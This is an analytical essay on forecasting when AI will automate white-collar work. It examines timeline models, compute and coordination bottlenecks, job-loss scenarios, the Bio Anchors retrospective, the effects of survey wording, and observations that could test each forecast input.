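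Forecasts also depend heavily on how the model handles feedback. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. These modeling changes affected the group's views more than new evidence since April 2025 did.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues added a simple method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that these programmers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to Automated Coder. On these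 estimates, the extra speed must rise from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If the current speed-up is only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, it would arrive in spring 2030.

Kokotajlo got almost the same date by extrapolating revenue and by extrapolating time horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he supplied the guesses for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced such guesses.

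The August forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. A forecaster who uses them in a three-part model therefore has to account for bans and deliberate pauses separately. The group's closest milestone to a white-collar end point is AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, but the group says that its step from research skills to general skills is very rough.

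### Limits to the feedback

Automated research might speed up progress less than these models suggest, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument with a standard economic formula. If research labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, the pace of progress is

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

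A negative ρ means extra labour can't fully replace missing compute. With ρ = −0.2 and no additional compute, ten times as much research labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it about 24 times as fast. Unlimited labour would make it 32 times as fast, close to Forethought's figure of about 30.

That limit depends heavily on ρ. The AI Futures Model's median value of −0.15 would raise it to about 100. The feedback in Davidson's model is possible under either limit, because it needs an average speed-up of only 2.4 to shorten 12 years to five. With ρ = −0.2, about seven times today's research labour would be enough to produce that speed-up. A shortage of compute for experiments is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence than to forecasts that office work will be automated sooner.

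Coordination could be another limit. As Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, two research teams doing the same work produce little more than one. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Some steps also have to happen in order. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers it hires, because someone has to test each improvement before building on it.

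How automating research affects progress depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating research improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, they don't hold progress back. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once rather than keep raising it indefinitely.

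AI agents doing research have some advantages over people here, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to explosive progress, but points out that hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can be divided. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work.

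Retraining is a more practical source of delay. A better algorithm helps only once a developer has trained a model with it, and when Lifland and colleagues added this step, their model projected somewhat slower progress after Automated Coder. The model leaves out automated chip design and production, which would speed up the projected progress, so Lifland and Halstead adjust their own forecasts to make very slow progress after that milestone less likely.

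### From automated work to lost jobs

Korinek and colleagues leave out most of these feedback loops. They assume paths for capability and adoption, then calculate the effects on jobs, wages and growth by 2030. In their model, faster research raises productivity slightly but does not lead to more automation. In the extreme scenario, it increases the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030.

The model allows for new tasks that people take on, rising demand as the economy grows, and the time displaced workers need to find other jobs. The table shows results for cognitive occupations, which here means management, professional, sales and office jobs.

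| Scenario at the start of 2030 | Cognitive work AI does alone | New tasks for people per task automated | Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3% | 0.5 | −0.5% | 2.9% |
| Substantial | 14% | 0.25 | −3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extreme | 43% | 0 | −21.5% | 17.9% |

Job losses are a poor measure of how much work organisations have handed over to AI, because employment falls by much less than the share of work that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, which increases demand for the cognitive work that people still do. Lower wages also limit job losses. If wages could adjust freely, cognitive employment would fall by only 1.3%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

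The model also can't represent a compute shortage that delays automation, because in it a shortage of capital, which includes chips, makes automation less profitable without reducing the amount of work that AI does. When capital responds much more slowly to demand, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%, but people still use AI for 48% of cognitive work.

Capability and adoption are both low in the modest scenario and both high in the extreme one, as if the two were perfectly correlated. Mixing the scenarios gives less extreme results. If capability follows the extreme scenario but adoption follows the modest one, people use AI for 16% of cognitive work in 2030. If capability is modest and adoption is extreme, they use it for 19%, the same as in the substantial scenario.

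The American public also expects capability and adoption to advance unevenly. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and converted their answers into the model's inputs. The median answers put capability close to the extreme scenario and adoption at the substantial one. Together, these medians imply that people will use AI for about 28% of cognitive work in 2030.

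## Which assumptions move the date most

How far an assumption moves the forecast date depends on how uncertain it is, and on whether something else would delay automation anyway.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose AI becomes able to do white-collar work in 2028 (a 25% chance), 2032 (50%) or 2040 (25%). Building enough hardware then takes 0, 2 or 5 years (60%, 30% and 10%), and adoption takes 3, 10 or 25 years (25%, 50% and 25%). Both delays start at the capability date, so the work is automated when the longer one ends. The three inputs are independent, and all of the numbers are made up.

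The chance that AI is doing the work is 31% by 2038 and 56% by 2042, so the median is 2042. The table shows how the forecast changes when one assumption changes.

| Change | Median | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2042 | 17.5% |
| Compute delays twice as long | 2042 | 13% |
| Adoption delays half as long | 2037 | 30% |
| Capability two years earlier | 2040 | 19% |
| Early capability always comes with fast adoption, and late with slow | 2042 | 25% |

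Moving every capability date by two years moves the result by two years, because both delays start from the capability date. Linking capability to adoption doesn't change the median but makes extreme outcomes more likely. The chance that AI still isn't doing the work in 2060 rises from 6% to 25%.

These changes differ in size, so the table isn't an entirely fair comparison. Another test is how much the median would change if the forecaster learned the true value of one input. Learning the adoption delay would put the median anywhere from 2035 to 2057, and learning the capability date would put it between 2038 and 2050. Learning the compute delay would leave it at 2042 in every case.

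Compute has little effect on the date here because the hardware arrives last only when it takes five years and adoption takes three, which happens in one case in 40. Hardware would move the median past 2042 only if it had a substantial chance of taking more than ten years.

Compute matters more if adoption is fast. With adoption delays of 1, 2 and 5 years, the median is 2034, and doubling the compute delays moves it to 2036. Compute also matters more if organisations wait for the hardware before they start to adopt, because the two delays then add up. In that case, doubling the compute delays moves the median from 2043 to 2046.

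A fall in investment could make the compute delays much longer. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would slow progress by only a year or two, because a company such as Google could buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and continue their work. A reader replied that investment in new chip factories would probably stop, so the computing power added each year would stay about the same. The reader's point matters more for white-collar automation, because running AI on all office work takes far more chips than continuing one developer's research.

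### The biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, often called Bio Anchors, shows how much one wrong input can distort a forecast. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if many copies were running.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains Cotra's method. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. It is unclear what counts as "training" a brain, so Cotra gave weight to six answers and kept 10% of the weight for the possibility that all were too low.

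| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Median number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| All the computation in the evolution of nervous systems | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
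| More than any of these | 10% | – |

The horizon is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. It ranges from one second to a billion seconds (about 30 years). Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

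Alexander looked back at the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He thinks Cotra was right about most things, including that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and that her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. The big mistake was the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year. It has been about 200%, so algorithms become three times as efficient every year.

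Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition. The best program in 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the best one in 2012 for the same performance, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and image recognition at the 2012 level had become easy. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time, all between six and eight months.

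GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon estimate is 3 × 10³⁴. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's, originally had effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms contributed 1.3-fold of that, physical compute contributed 1.9-fold. In practice, algorithms have contributed about 3-fold a year and physical compute about 3.6-fold.

| Assumed growth | Effective compute per year | Reaches 3 × 10³⁴ |
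|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 5.8-fold | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Algorithmic progress was the larger error, but only slightly on these figures, and correcting either one removes most of the delay. (Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth in total. This is probably a slip, since he also gives 3.6-fold as the actual growth of physical compute.)

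The growth rate also determines how much the other inputs matter. The short- and long-horizon estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. Effective compute takes almost 13 years to grow that much at 2.5-fold a year, but less than five at 10.7-fold. The horizon therefore added much more uncertainty to Cotra's forecast than it would at today's growth rates.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, but the model used a single value for it where it needed a range. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who called the model overconfident for this reason. A range that included progress of 200% a year would have given early dates much more than an 8% chance.

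A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that a better figure for algorithmic progress would have changed Cotra's forecast. If 2050 sounded reasonable in 2020, Cotra might have unconsciously adjusted another input to keep that date. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room for adjustment because there was only one study of algorithmic progress to use, but Cotra's report cites a second, from 2013. The commenter also pointed out that Cotra later shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so the model had room for other dates. This doesn't show whether social pressure affected the original forecast. Forecasters can guard against such pressure by writing down their inputs before calculating the date.

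*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

### Davidson's model with new inputs

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) provides some evidence on that dispute by putting newer figures into Davidson's model, which simulates how investment and automation speed up AI progress. With its original settings, the model predicted AI capable of essentially all economic tasks, including physical ones, in about 2040.

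Crox raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, based on data from Epoch AI, and lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations.

| Settings | Full automation possible |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight. Together they bring it forward by only about 11, because a lower requirement leaves less time for faster growth to shorten. Crox also calculated three scenarios. The aggressive one keeps growth at its current rate and reaches full automation in 2026. The other two assume that growth slows, with the central one reaching full automation in 2027 or 2028 and the conservative one in 2035. The headline result, 2030,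 is the average of the three.

Epoch AI's growth figures, to which Alexander attributes the move to 2030, bring the date forward only to late 2034 on their own. The lower requirement has the larger effect, whichever change is applied first. The LessWrong post therefore has a good point, at least about Davidson's version of the model.

But the new requirement is much less certain than the new growth rate. Crox guessed that the best AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times more effective compute. The 2.5% is hard to check, but it matters little, because if those systems could automate only 1%, the requirement would rise to 5 × 10³², which adds less than five months at 12-fold growth. The million-fold assumption matters more. Each further factor of ten adds about 11 months, and nobody will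 know the true figure until AI can do the hardest tasks.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Some forecasters take their capability date from a survey of experts, but that date depends heavily on which question the experts are asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in which the median date was 2047 for automating all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations. The paper examines this 69-year gap.

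Grace and colleagues' surveys in 2016 and 2022 had also found a gap of more than 60 years between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. They don't know the reason, but they suggest several. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered adoption, although both questions told them not to.

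Even with the same definition, forecast dates can differ widely depending on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the answer was 17 years away. When they asked for the probability at fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, the 50% point was 34 years away. They weighted both versions equally because they didn't know which was more accurate.

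AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining answers to the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. Combined this way, experts' answers give a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the uncertainty better than a single median would, but it also covers physical work, so a forecast for white-collar work needs a separate question.

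*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, was 2047.

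This date is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, which is odd because the 2023 survey included physical work. The two surveys had different respondents, and the newer one requires most of a panel to agree that AGI has arrived, which could happen years after it does. Still, the comparison is a reason not to put much weight on any single survey median.

### Probability reserved for "never"

The 2050 median in the newer survey assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and the overall median is about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not ignores the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

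If n is the probability that the end point never arrives, the overall median is the date at which the distribution for the remaining cases reaches

0.5 / (1 − n)

With n at 20%, that is 62.5%. If n is more than 50%, there is no median date at all.

In the invented example, a 10% chance of "never" leaves the median at 2042, 20% moves it to 2045 and 40% moves it to 2057. If capability, compute and adoption each have an independent 10% chance of never arriving, the chance that at least one never arrives is 27%, and the median is 2050. If all three 10% figures reflect the same risk, such as a permanent ban on advanced AI, the total should be 10%, and the median stays at 2042.

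A forecaster should say what "never" means for each requirement. AI might never learn some kinds of work, or a country might always require human judges. A law of that kind rules out automating 100% of white-collar work but barely affects a forecast of when 50% will be automated.

### Counting one obstacle twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes a cost limit, so the survey's date already accounts for part of the compute requirement. A forecaster who uses that date for capability and then adds time for AI to become affordable counts part of the delay twice.

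The error is small if the price of a fixed level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has found. In Ryan Greenblatt's example, the first expert AI costs ten times as much as the people it replaces. At that rate, its cost would fall to the limit of five times the human cost after about three months, and would match the human cost in less than a year.

Counting the same obstacle twice makes a forecast too late. Suppose an AI system for hospitals needs four years of safety trials. A forecaster might include the trials in the capability date, because an untested system doesn't meet the required standard, and again in the adoption delay, because hospitals won't buy one. This would move the median in the invented example from 2042 to 2046. To avoid double counting, the forecaster can estimate how long each requirement (capability, compute and adoption) would take if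 the other two were already met, and assign the trials to only one of them.

### Fixed and improving trends

Forecasters who extend a trend must also decide whether its speed will change. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of how long METR's time horizons take to double, from a median of 5.5 months to 4 months for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks AI needs to replace a developer's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

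These changes assume a constant doubling time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that for some software tasks each doubling will be easier than the last. If an AI can notice and fix its own mistakes, it can keep working for as long as the task takes, so at some point task length stops being an obstacle.

The table starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

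| Doubling time | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | August 2030 | May 2031 |
| 4 months | June 2029 | end of 2029 |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | June 2028 | August 2028 |

Tripling the required horizon delays the forecast date by about six months if the doubling time stays at four months, but by only two months if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the second case, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. The choice of trend can therefore matter more than the choice of threshold, which is also why one parameter in the AI Futures Project's larger model could move a forecast by two decades.

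For white-collar work in general, it is safer to assume a constant trend. Redwood Research limits its argument to tasks that are easy to check, and says that on many other tasks AI has poor judgment and struggles to recognise its mistakes. Trends can also slow down. Crox expects training compute to grow more slowly because otherwise each of the largest developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training by about 2030.

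### Observations that would test each input

Most of these forecasts are for dates years away, but some of their inputs can be tested much sooner. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview almost reached that figure before the survey closed. The same experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, so a model that reached eight hours in 2027 would show that they were too cautious again.

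For white-collar work, tests of whole projects would be more informative. The best score on the Remote Labor Index will be about 34% in July 2027 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points a month, or about 73% if the odds of success keep growing at the same rate. One more year of results should show which projection is closer.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should reconsider late dates if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. METR's model assumes that AI had already automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, but this is an estimate, and AI developers could measure the share better than outsiders can.

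Forecasters can check the compute input against chip shipments. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. One quarter of data from one supplier is too little to change a forecast, but several quarters of falling shipments across the industry would be a reason to lengthen the compute delays.

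Prices would help show what caused such a fall. If chips were scarce, AI companies would raise prices or ration use. With too few customers, prices would fall and data centres would stand partly idle. In that case, the forecaster should change the adoption input instead.

Adoption moves the date most in the invented example, but it is the hardest input to test. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives median forecasts for the change in total US employment of +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. These will be easy to check against official statistics, but employment can stay high while AI takes over many tasks. A better test would be to survey the same workers repeatedly about how many hours of their former work AI now does without supervision.

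Individual occupations could provide earlier evidence. One forecaster on Metaculus notes that the number of photo processing workers in the United States took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had made most of the work obsolete. If the number of bookkeepers halves within two years of AI becoming able to do all their work, adoption delays based on the history of the PC are too long. If the number has barely changed after five years, even the ten-year delay in the invented example may be too short.
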